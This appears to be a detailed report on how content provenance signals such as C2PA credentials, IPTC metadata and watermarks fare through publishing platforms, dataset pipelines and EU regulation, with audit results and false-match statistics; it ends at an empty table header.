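# Whether Provenance Signals Survive AI Data Pipelines and Model Training

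## Provenance signals and the path from a model's output to a new training set

A provenance signal is anything in, or linked to, a piece of content or an AI model that gives evidence of its origin. An image file can hold a signed note that names the program that made it. A paragraph of text can hold a statistical pattern in its choice of words that readers do not notice but the right software can measure. AI companies have added these signals to some of their output for several years, mainly so that people could check where a picture or an article came from. European Union law has required them to do so since August 2026.

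Much of the data used to train AI models comes from the web, where people now post the output of earlier models alongside their own work. A developer who wants to keep that output out of a training set needs a way to recognise it after it has passed through websites, crawlers and cleaning software. Others want to establish model lineage, the chain of models and data behind a given model, for instance when a company suspects that a competitor trained on its chatbot's answers. Both uses depend on how many of these steps a provenance signal survives, which varies a good deal with the kind of signal.

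### Three kinds of signal

A picture from an image generator can carry all three kinds of provenance signal at once. The most elaborate is a Content Credential, or C2PA manifest, which is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits. Its format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

A manifest consists mainly of assertions, which are statements about the file, for example that a generative model created it or that someone later cropped it. One assertion contains the hard binding, a cryptographic hash that ties the manifest to the exact bytes of the file, excluding the manifest itself. (A hash is a short string computed from data; changing one byte of the data produces a completely different string.) The program that makes the file lists the hashes of all the assertions in a summary, called the claim, and signs the claim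 with a private cryptographic key. The signature comes with a certificate that identifies the signer. Verification software tests the signature against the certificate, then recomputes the hashes of the assertions and the file. If anyone has altered an assertion or a pixel since the signing, one of these checks fails.

The signature shows who made the statements and that nobody has changed them since, but a signer can still sign something false. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the result by describing it as an assurance that the signed information is accurate.

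Ordinary embedded metadata, meaning descriptive fields inside a file, can also record where content came from, but without cryptography. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a field named Digital Source Type, in which the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a trained model generated the content. Any program can read the field, and can also write, change or remove it without leaving a trace unless the field is one of the signed assertions in a manifest.

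A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words, so it doesn't depend on a file header. Susser and colleagues point out that a watermark should remain detectable after considerable alteration, whereas a signature should break when someone alters the document. Watermarks now in wide use carry less detail than a manifest, which can record the program, the date and the edits. They mostly indicate only whether a given company's system was involved. Providers can also combine the two through a soft binding, which uses a watermark, or a fingerprint computed from the content, to find a stored manifest after the file has lost its own copy.

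### How a keyed test works

Detecting a watermark requires a key, the secret value that determines the pattern. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the principle for text. A language model writes one word at a time, and when several words would serve about equally well, it uses a random number to choose between them. A watermarking model derives that number from the key and the preceding few words. The word choices look just as random to a reader, but someone with the key can measure how closely the text matches the choices the key favours.

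A simplified scheme shows how this becomes a test. Suppose that the key gives every word, in its context, a score of 0 or 1. In unmarked text half the words score 1, by luck, and in marked text 60% do. A 200-word text with no mark should then score about 100. If a text scores 120, the p-value, which is the probability of a score at least this high if no mark were present, is about 0.003. In a 50-word text the same 60% is a score of 30, and unmarked text gets that far one time in ten. In a 1,000-word text it is a score of 600, with a p-value of roughly one in seven billion. (A p-value of 0.003 does not mean a 99.7% chance that the text is marked. That chance depends also on how common marked text is in the collection at hand.)

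Whoever runs the detector has to set a threshold. In this scheme, a threshold of 117 for 200-word texts keeps the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked items that the detector flags, just under 1%. The true-positive rate, the share of marked items that it flags, is about 69%. For 50-word texts under the same 1% limit, the true-positive rate is about 16%. A lower threshold would flag more marked text at both lengths, but also more unmarked text.

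A text watermark is limited by the length of the text and by how freely the model can choose its words. Where only one word is right, as with the second word of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* (Anthropic's example), the watermark can't affect the choice. Computer code leaves the model fewer choices than a story does, so the watermark in code is weaker. Susser and colleagues similarly say that images, audio and video offer much more room for a watermark than text.

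### From output to training set

The path begins with generation, the only stage the provider fully controls. The provider's software adds the watermark during or right after generation, and attaches a manifest when it writes a file. Text that a user copies from a chat window is not in a file, so it cannot carry metadata.

A person may then edit the output by rewriting sentences, cropping the picture, having the text translated or pasting AI paragraphs into their own article. Software that supports C2PA can add a new manifest that refers to the old one, but much other software drops the manifest when it saves the file. Someone then publishes the result, often on a website that resizes and recompresses uploads. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ways metadata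 gets lost or broken. Audits of platforms have measured how often this happens.

Later a crawler downloads the page's text, and perhaps its image files, for a dataset. Preprocessing software then extracts the main passage of text from the web page and discards menus, near-copies and pages that look like junk. For images, it typically decodes each file, shrinks the picture to a standard size and stores it with a caption. The words and pixels survive in some form, but the file header is usually lost unless the people who built the pipeline copy its contents into a separate field.

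Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it can predict words or reconstruct images. The original documents do not remain in the model as files that anyone could inspect. The same is true of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on additional data, and of distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs or scores of a teacher model. After training, only the new model's output can be examined, along with its weights if the developer has released them. These may contain a trace of the old watermark, which is then called an inherited watermark. The research literature calls this property radioactivity.

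Some signals start in the model rather than in its output. A weight mark is a watermark in a model's parameters. Anyone who runs the model produces marked output or can test the model for the mark. A model fingerprint is any feature of the weights or behaviour, planted or natural, that makes a model or its descendants recognisable. These signals don't have to survive being copied across the web, but they do have to survive fine-tuning and other changes to the model.

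### Three meanings of "survive"

To say that a signal "survives" can mean that it is still present in the copy, that a detector still finds it at a fixed false-positive rate, or that a model inherits it from marked training data.

A signal can be present without being detectable. If a blogger quotes 50 words from a 1,000-word article that carries the simplified watermark described above, the quoted words keep their pattern exactly, but a detector that flags virtually every such article will flag only about one in six such quotations. Similarly, a platform may copy a Content Credentials manifest faithfully into a resized image, but verification will fail because the hard binding no longer matches the bytes, even though every assertion is still readable.

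The false-positive rate must be fixed because any detector can find 100% of marked items by flagging everything. A true-positive rate of 80% is much more useful when the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked documents than when it wrongly flags 20%. Someone searching billions of web pages will want a limit far stricter than 1%.

A model does not necessarily inherit a provenance signal that reaches its training set. Training software does not usually feed image file headers to the model, so a manifest stored there would leave no trace in the model's output, even if it reached the training set intact. A watermark is part of the material the model learns from, so it could leave a trace. Only experiments can show whether it does and how much marked material that takes.

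### Who marks what in December 2026

SynthID, Google's group of watermarks, has come closest to being a common choice. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that Google uses it in most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video. According to InfoQ (2026), Google has built it into the production systems of its Gemini models and released the text version's code for use with open models.

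OpenAI has attached Content Credentials, a form of metadata, to images since 2024, and added SynthID in May 2026 because metadata is often lost along the way. It turned to text last. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, dated 5 October 2026, OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and sets out a phased approach. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, calls the system textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that API customers, who build OpenAI's models into their own software, could switch it on at once, and that marking in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would follow in the EU "within weeks".

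Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, for its Claude models. In August 2026 the company said it would apply the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, several of which predate the law.

| Provider | Content | Signal | Start and scope | Who can check |
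|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Most AI-generated text, images, audio and video | SynthID | Built into Gemini's production systems | The text version's code is public; finding Google's own marks also takes Google's key |
| OpenAI | Images | C2PA and SynthID | C2PA since 2024, SynthID since 19 May 2026; supported images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API | Anyone, with OpenAI's public verification tool |
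| OpenAI | Audio | SynthID | Since 31 July 2026; supported audio from ChatGPT and the API | Anyone, with the same tool |
| OpenAI | Text | textGrain | Announced 5 October 2026; optional in the API worldwide, and for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU | Researchers first |
| Anthropic | Text | A version of SynthID-Text | Models launched from 2 August 2026 at launch, earlier ones in stages; 19 models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, worldwide | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers, and selected businesses that must check their own output |
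| Anthropic | Files such as PNG and JPEG | C2PA | The same models, where a platform lets Claude create files | Anyone, with the free Claude Content Checker |

Coverage, the share of AI-generated content that had a detectable mark when it was generated, is therefore incomplete, especially for text. ChatGPT's answers from before October 2026 have no textGrain mark, and the plan for ChatGPT excludes users outside the EU. Six older Claude models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Better detectors cannot fill these gaps, because the text was never marked.

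OpenAI and Anthropic both warn against drawing conclusions from a missing mark. OpenAI's tool reports an inconclusive result when it finds no mark, and the company's help page lists possible reasons, including an unsupported product, stripped metadata, a watermark degraded by compression or cropping, and an audio clip that is too short. Anthropic says that AI may have been involved even when no mark is detected, and mentions heavy editing, paraphrase, translation and very short passages. A missing mark must also be inconclusive for SynthID in Gemini, since a keyed test can find only the pattern that belongs to its key.

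A watermarked document may still contain a person's ideas. People ask Claude to translate or summarise their own writing, and a translation carries the watermark throughout because Claude chose every word. Anthropic says the test cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A developer who discards every watermarked document from a training set will therefore lose some ideas that came from people.

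### What European law requires

Most of the text marking in the table exists because of Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. It obliges providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

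The article sets no threshold for robustness. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) goes further. Signing it is voluntary, and the Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while everyone else has to justify their own methods to the national authorities.

For images, audio, video and text in a container such as a PDF, signatories to the Code must use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text is exempt. The duty applies above 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although according to the Code the result may be less reliable than in very long text.

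The Code requires marking and detection together to withstand typical processing, as far as technically feasible. Its examples include recompression, screenshots, cropping, word substitution, paraphrase, cycles of translation, and printing and rescanning. Signatories must also assess resistance to deliberate removal and forgery. For all of this they use the same performance measures as for unaltered content, such as the error rate. The Code sets no minimum true-positive rate or maximum false-positive rate, and until recognised benchmarks exist, each signatory tests against its own, so two companies can both report that their marks are robust and mean quite different things.

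The Code's examples of processing also do not include training a model. Signatories must do their best to retain existing metadata when their system takes in marked content and transforms it, but this requirement does not seem to cover content that a developer collects for training. Signatories that run platforms or search engines are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata. A provider could therefore meet every commitment even if its marks are lost during preprocessing, and the Code does not address whether a later model inherits them.

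For text, the Commission also paid for an independent study. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, sorts the available techniques into five families:

- watermarking
- structural marking
- metadata
- logging, in which a provider keeps records of its output against which it can check a text
- AI-generated text detection, which looks for the habits of machine prose and needs no mark

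Puccetti suggests structural marking for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. People who run such a model on their own hardware can leave out any watermark that depends on the provider's software, so a lasting mark would have to come from the weights.

Puccetti judges that none of the five families meets all the requirements of Article 50, because there is a trade-off between surviving edits and resisting forgery. If a mark survives heavy editing, a third party can change what the text says without removing the mark, making the provider appear responsible for words it never generated. Marks that nobody can forge, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove. Using both kinds together helps but doesn't eliminate either weakness.

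Puccetti also finds that no technique is interoperable unless providers agree among themselves and with the authorities. This lack of interoperability may be the most immediate obstacle to filtering a dataset, since each provider's detector recognises only that provider's marks. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt a remedy, such as a common way of routing queries to the right detector, a publicly readable signpost in the content or a shared detection service.

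Access to detectors may also be limited. The Code lets signatories restrict their text detectors to verified experts for as long as the results remain unreliable. Its examples of such experts include regulators, journalists and research organisations, but not commercial AI developers. The restriction also excludes the general public. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reported on 2 December that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the absence of effective detection tools for the public. According to Anthropic, Aaronson's 2022 proposal began this family of text watermarks.

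## Checking whether Content Credentials and other metadata survive publishing and sharing

Anyone can check a Content Credential with free software, whereas detectors for text watermarks are harder to access. But the credential is often gone by the time anyone looks. Social media platforms and news websites usually publish new files made from the uploaded one, and the credential is not copied into them automatically.

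### From the uploaded file to the published one

Take a JPEG picture from ChatGPT. The file holds technical headers, blocks of metadata that include the manifest, and the compressed picture. When a user posts it, the platform's server usually receives all of this, and at that moment its software could verify the credential. (Some phone apps shrink pictures before sending them, and the credential may then disappear on the phone.)

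The server next decodes the file, decompressing the picture into a grid of pixel values that has no place for metadata. Software shrinks the grid, often to several sizes for different screens, and an encoder compresses each version into a new file, perhaps in another format such as WebP. The encoder writes new headers, but it adds the old metadata only if a programmer has set it up to do so. Programmers may leave it out because metadata makes files larger and can reveal where a user took a photo.

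C2PA states in its security guidance that Content Credentials are designed to detect tampering but do not protect against the complete removal of a manifest. IPTC (2026) tells publishers that the metadata is "removable by design" and argues that forcing it to persist might harm compatibility and users' control.

Copying the old manifest into the new file doesn't help, because the manifest's hard binding is a hash that no longer matches the file's bytes. Re-encoding a picture breaks this binding even if the size stays the same, though the signature and the other assertions would still pass. The verification software reports only that the hashes differ, so it shows the same failure for a harmless resize as for an altered face.

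A program can copy an unsigned IPTC field into a resized picture, and the field will be as readable as before because no hash ties it to the image's bytes. Unsigned fields are therefore easier to carry through an upload than signed Content Credentials, though they are less trustworthy.

To publish a picture with a working credential, a platform has to behave like an editing program that supports C2PA:

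1. It verifies the incoming manifest against the original file, before decoding anything.
2. It resizes and re-encodes the picture.
3. For each new version it writes a new manifest, which names the original as an ingredient (C2PA's term for a source file), carries the original manifest along and lists the resizing as an action.
4. It computes a new hard binding from the new bytes and signs the result with its own certificate.

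C2PA requires every standard manifest to record whether the software created the content or opened existing content for editing, so a platform cannot present a resized picture as new. Readers must also trust the platform, because the original hard binding refers to a file they don't have, and only the platform's signature connects that file to the picture on their screen.

Keeping manifests also takes storage space. The blogger Sean Goedecke observes that a picture sent as a Facebook message comes back without its manifest, and he estimates that manifests add tens or hundreds of kilobytes per file. At 100 kilobytes each, manifests for a billion pictures would need another 100 terabytes for each size in which the platform stores them. Goedecke doubts that platforms will accept this without more regulation.

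### Four outcomes that look alike

A credential can meet four different fates on a platform, and most audits can distinguish only some of them.

| Outcome | In the downloaded file | On the page | What someone who collects the file can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | A manifest that verifies | A label, or nothing | Who signed it and what they declared |
| Read, then dropped | No manifest | A label | Nothing, unless they also save the label |
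| Ignored | No manifest | Nothing | Nothing |
| Kept but invalid | A manifest that fails verification | A label, a warning or nothing | What someone declared, without proof that it belongs to this file |

Counting labels does not show whether a platform kept a credential or discarded it after reading it, and inspecting only downloaded files does not show whether the platform ever read it. Even with both methods, an outsider cannot distinguish a platform that ignores credentials from one that uses them without showing it. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

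The label matters to people scrolling past a picture, but a developer who later collects the picture for training mostly gets the file rather than the label.

### What happened to test uploads

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested the files themselves most directly. In October 2025, its reporters generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file had a Content Credential naming OpenAI as the issuer. They then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and viewers had to open the description to see its note that the clip was "Altered or synthetic content".

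This result comes from one video, and video is a harder case than images. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images. Still, a platform that removes metadata during ordinary processing will remove it from nearly every file of that type, so a single upload with default settings is more informative here than it would be for a detector that makes random errors.

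Indicator's larger audits count labels. For the first, published in October 2025, it made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool.

For the second audit, in March 2026, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, every platform except Instagram had improved, but the best one labelled only 67%. Whether a post was labelled depended on the tool, the platform and even the device used to upload it.

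### One company's label in a field that others do not read

IPTC found that much of the failure in the March results followed a pattern. OpenAI and Google both write the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", or a similar one from the same IPTC vocabulary, inside a signed C2PA manifest. Meta AI writes it in the unsigned Digital Source Type field. A platform that checks only one of these places misses values written in the other.

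| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | What the platform appeared to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA manifests from OpenAI and Google, but not the IPTC field |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC field and OpenAI's manifests, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's manifests, but not the IPTC field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the IPTC field |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | The IPTC field, but not C2PA manifests |

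LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, but each failed on a different company's content. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's and Meta's content but not Google's, because Google uses a different version of the C2PA specification with more complex assertions. If the test files were split about evenly among the three companies, each score reflects a compatibility fault with one company's files, which a software update could fix, rather than random signal loss across all files.

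Indicator notes that Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to add Content Credentials to the output of meta.ai. IPTC advises that generators write both the signed manifest and the plain metadata field, to give the declaration the best chance of reaching every platform.

TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), and Rijo's *Explaining IPTC metadata* (2026) reports that Google and Meta now read the IPTC fields to label AI images. However, platforms that read metadata don't necessarily preserve it. LinkedIn puts a small "cr" pin on pictures with valid credentials, and users can click it to see who signed them. But IPTC found that the picture LinkedIn displays contains no C2PA metadata, so anyone who downloads that copy has no credentials to verify.

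### Credentials on publishers' own websites

Publishers control their own servers, so they could keep credentials even where social platforms don't, but few images on their sites have any. IPTC's regular crawl, Metawatch, checks every image it fetches for an embedded manifest and appears to sample mainly news sites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a manifest on 1 July 2026, up from 0.09% in May.

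All 15 came from eight sites. Four were on the website of IPTC, which signs the pictures in its blog posts. The others were on news sites: Kloop in Kyrgyzstan, The Astana Times in Kazakhstan, Mauriactu in Mauritania, Le Pays in Chad, 237actu in Cameroon, Livedoor News in Japan and The Kathmandu Post in Nepal. Without IPTC's pictures, the share falls to about 0.16%.

A picture may lack a manifest because the website's software removed it, or because the camera or program that made the picture never wrote one, and Metawatch does not distinguish between the two. Most news photographs probably never had a manifest, since only a few recent cameras sign their pictures. So 0.22% is a fair estimate of how often a crawler of such sites will find a credential, but not of how often credentials survive publishing. It also leaves out manifests that a publisher stores on a separate server.

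Thirteen of the 15 manifests verified. One had an expired certificate. In the other, the signature was valid but the hash no longer matched the file. IPTC says the typical cause is a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers that keep copies of a site's files close to its readers and often recompress the images. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, so some AI-generated pictures do pass through a newsroom's systems with the record of their origin intact.

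IPTC advises publishers to configure their CDN and content management system to preserve metadata, and to sign every size of every image. Where that fails, a soft binding may help find a stored copy of the manifest. *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026) describes a working system for websites that run on Drupal, a widely used publishing system. One module reads an uploaded image's credential and suggests how to classify the image, another records the editor's decision and writes the visible label, and a third embeds that decision in the published copies and signs them.

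A publisher may also have good reason to discard a file's existing provenance record. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary maker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name when she installed it, so the metadata could identify her. For such cases IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher strips all C2PA metadata and adds a new manifest containing only the information it is willing to vouch for.

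The published file then has a valid credential but no longer contains the generator's manifest. If an AI model made the picture, readers will learn this only if the publisher declared it again. An audit that checks for valid manifests would count such a file as a success.

### How far to trust a credential that survives

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specification, partly with formal methods, which check mathematically what a protocol allows. They also tested validators, the programs that verify credentials. They concluded that C2PA fails to meet its own security claims and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

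One of their cases concerns a Nikon Z6 III, which Adam Horshack showed could sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked its certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns. Accepting such a signature as valid is an especially serious error for someone who wants to keep AI images out of a dataset, because the signature looks like proof that a camera took the image.

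Credentials can also stop verifying over time. A picture from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The expired certificate in Metawatch's sample shows the same problem on a live website. Anyone who archives images should therefore verify the credentials when the images arrive and keep a dated record of the result.

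Golaszewski and colleagues add that a hard binding may exclude parts of a file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left location data out of the binding, so the researchers could change the location without the validator detecting it. They also found that timestamps can be replaced without detection and that C2PA certifies products largely on the basis of manufacturers' own reports.

A broader objection is that people expect too much of even a flawless credential. *Digital Provenance*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake, warns against overstating what these systems can do for security, citing *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a commentary from the American research institute RAND. A record of a file's origin does not establish that its content is accurate or complete.

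C2PA's supporters accept that last point. IPTC responds to the technical criticisms by saying that recent versions have dealt with problems in the early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps, and that the certification programme vets products before they join the official trust list. IPTC also cites a review by intelligence agencies of five countries, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* (January 2025). It calls the field of provenance standards "nascent" and urges organisations to start preparing.

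IPTC's reply is too general to settle the matter, with no specific answer on revoked certificates or on validators that contradict each other. Golaszewski and colleagues tested recent versions, not early ones. They say that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns.

Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, had already acknowledged many limits of provenance signals. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report from January, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn of "reversal" attacks that make real pictures look synthetic and synthetic ones look real. They propose that public tools show only high-confidence results, meaning a manifest that verifies or a watermark that leads back to one. Ordinary offline cameras would not qualify unless they had secure hardware for signing, which fits the Nikon case. They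 also want platforms to let users download the complete manifest, though Young says in Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* that it isn't possible to stop certain platforms from stripping provenance signals.

The two camps disagree mainly about whether C2PA is ready for use. For filtering training data, that depends on what the credential declares. A valid manifest in which OpenAI declares its own image to be AI-generated is fairly good evidence, because OpenAI has little to gain from lying about it, and a forged declaration would only lead the developer to discard one genuine picture. A manifest that attributes an image to a camera deserves more caution. A missing manifest is nearly worthless as evidence while so many platforms remove manifests, though IPTC hopes that absence will one day be a warning sign.

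### How to test a publishing route

Because routes differ widely and change with software updates, publishers and dataset builders should test the ones they depend on. The test needs only a few files and a free validator, such as IPTC's Origin Verify.

1. **Prepare the files.** Generate pictures with tools from several companies, including one that writes a C2PA manifest and one that writes the plain IPTC field. Verify each file first, because a missing credential may never have been there: the version of Sora for software developers, for instance, added none. Include a copy exported without metadata as a control. If the platform labels the control as well, it is relying on something else, such as a watermark.
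2. **Upload them as ordinary users would.** Keep the default settings, and use both a browser and a phone. Try each file format that matters, since the platform may process JPEG and PNG files differently.
3. **Record what the page shows.** Note the exact wording of any label and whether a viewer has to click to find it.
4. **Download every version.** Save the thumbnail, the picture as displayed and the file behind the download button, if there is one. On a publisher's site, fetch the images through the CDN as a reader's browser would.
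5. **Compare each download with the original.** If the two files have the same hash, the platform has not touched the file. Otherwise check whether a manifest is present, whether its signature and hard binding verify, who signed it, whether it names the original as an ingredient, and whether the declaration of AI origin is still there. Look for the IPTC field separately. Run a second validator, and write down the date and version of both.

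Varied test uploads are more informative than repeated ones, because 20 uploads of the same file from the same phone will probably all go through the same software and give the same result. Even if 20 uploads chosen at random from a site's normal traffic all lose their credentials, the true survival rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

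## Recovering lost credentials with watermarks in images, audio and video

If a platform removes the manifest from an uploaded picture, the published picture can still be used to find the manifest, provided the original publisher has prepared for this. This kind of link, called a soft binding, requires a copy of the manifest on a server and a reliable way to match an altered picture to the right record.

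### Finding the manifest again

With a watermark, the procedure has five steps, two of them before publication:

1. The publisher's software chooses an identifier, a string of bits that no other file in the repository has, and embeds it in the pixels as a watermark.
2. The software writes and signs the manifest, which names the watermarking method and the identifier, and stores a copy in the repository.
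3. Someone who later finds a copy without a manifest runs the matching decoder, which reads the bits from the pixels.
4. A program sends the bits to the repository, which returns the manifest filed under them. C2PA has defined a standard interface for this query.
5. The person compares the returned record with the copy at hand.

Embedding the watermark has to come first because it changes the pixels and would break a hard binding computed earlier. The last step is necessary because the returned manifest's hard binding will fail on a resized copy, and C2PA does not allow a soft binding to replace it. A successful lookup therefore suggests that the copy derives from the recorded file, but not that the copy is unaltered.

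A fingerprint is a short code computed from the content itself, so it doesn't require embedding an identifier. The publisher stores the code with the manifest, and a lookup computes the code of an altered copy and searches for the closest match. The method also works for pictures that were already public without a watermark. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) counted 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints on C2PA's list of soft-binding methods in September 2026.

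A watermark lookup needs the right decoder, which may not be public. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies restrict their detectors because releasing one weakens the watermark's security. A soft binding also doesn't cryptographically tie the altered picture to the manifest, so if someone copies a watermark onto another picture, the lookup returns a genuine manifest that belongs to a different picture.

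A lookup can also return the wrong record by accident. A decoder outputs bits for any picture, marked or not, and those bits may happen to match a registered identifier. Two files can also share an identifier if it is short. AudioSeal, an audio watermark, holds only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 identifiers. When Kazempourradi and colleagues assigned random identifiers to 200 tracks, two tracks received the same one.

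With fingerprints, the risk of a false match grows with the size of the repository. If a comparison with one record produces a false match with probability *p*, searching *N* records produces *Np* false matches on average. If *p* is one in ten million, a repository of about 99,000 pictures returns an average of one false match for every hundred unregistered pictures searched, and a repository of ten million would return one for every unregistered picture.

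Most of the false matches in Kazempourradi and colleagues' image tests were near-copies, such as the same artwork on phone cases for different models. Counting these as separate files cut the detection rate of the best image fingerprint from 75.5% to 21.2%, because the threshold had to be much stricter. Comparing fine detail with the stored original, as in the fifth step, removed only 76 of 180 false matches, since near-copies share that detail too. The publisher has to decide whether such variants belong under one record.

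Publishers who use both watermarks and fingerprints should embed the watermark before computing the fingerprint. For 62% of the test images, the watermark alone changed the ISCC code, an openly standardised fingerprint, so much that it no longer matched the code of the unmarked original.

### Embedding and reading an identifier

Most recent image watermarks use two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a picture and a string of bits and makes faint changes to the pixels. The decoder takes a picture and outputs one number per bit, which software rounds to 0 or 1. Developers train the two together, and they compress, crop or blur the marked pictures before passing them to the decoder, so that the encoder learns patterns the decoder can still read.

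Fairoze and colleagues define a watermark as successful if, for a picture *x*, a message *m* and any transformation *T* from a given set, Decode(*T*(Encode(*x*, *m*))) equals *m* with probability at least 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is a small tolerance for failure. Robustness is therefore defined only for the transformations in that set, so a developer who leaves out rotation makes no guarantee about rotated pictures.

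Processing usually flips some of the watermark's bits, and systems commonly handle this in two ways. TrustMark, an image watermark, uses an error-correcting code. Of its 100 bits, 61 hold the identifier, 35 let the decoder repair errors and 4 give the version. Other systems accept a match when at least *k* of the *n* decoded bits agree with an expected identifier.

The second rule allows a simple calculation of the false-match probability. Suppose that an unmarked picture decodes to *n* independent coin flips. The probability that at least *k* of them agree with the expected identifier is

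*P* = [C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k*+1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* positions out of *n*. Take a 32-bit watermark and require 30 matching bits. There are 496 ways to match exactly 30 bits, 32 ways to match 31 and one way to match all 32, which makes 529 out of about 4.29 billion possible strings. *P* is then about 0.00000012, or one in eight million. With *k* = 29, *P* rises to about 1.3 in a million, so 30 is the lowest threshold that keeps it under one in a million.

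| Bits in the watermark | Matches required for *P* below one in a million | Wrong bits allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Impossible: even a perfect match has a probability of 1 in 65,536 | – |
| 32 | 30 | 2 |
| 100 | 74 | 26 |
| 256 | 167 | 89 |

These thresholds assume that the verifier expects one particular identifier. Someone who finds a picture on the web does not know which identifier to expect and must compare the decoded bits with every registered one. With a million 32-bit identifiers in the repository, an unmarked picture has up to a 12% chance of matching one of them. Longer watermarks allow a stricter threshold.

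It is even riskier to rely only on a decoder's report that it found a code. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran TrustMark on four versions each of 85 unmarked images. The decoder reported a valid code in at least one version of 5.9% to 15.3% of the images, depending on the TrustMark variant, because error correction can turn random bits into a valid code. None of these results reached 74 matches with the expected identifier. A dataset builder should therefore treat a TrustMark code as evidence only if it leads to a record in a repository.

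### How many unmarked files a low error rate requires

The benchmark found no false matches in 85 images, but the 95% confidence interval for the false-match rate extends to 4.2%, so the result can't establish a rate of one in a million. The upper limit is 7.7% for the benchmark's 46 audio clips and 46% for its six video clips. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that bringing the upper limit below one in a thousand requires testing 3,688 unmarked files without a single false match.

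The upper limit is roughly 3.7 divided by the number of files, so directly demonstrating a false-positive rate of one in a million would take about 3.7 million unmarked files. Resized copies of the same picture don't count as extra files because they tend to give the same result. Claims of very low false-positive rates for these watermarks therefore rest mostly on the coin-flip model. The unmarked images in the benchmark fit that model closely, which supports the claims but doesn't prove them.

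### What ordinary processing does to the mark

Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a company that makes provenance software, tested 12 openly available watermarking methods, none developed by the company. They did not test SynthID, which Google and OpenAI use, so the results do not apply directly to it. The table gives the share of bits that the decoder read correctly. Random guessing would get 50% right.

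| Medium | Processing | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
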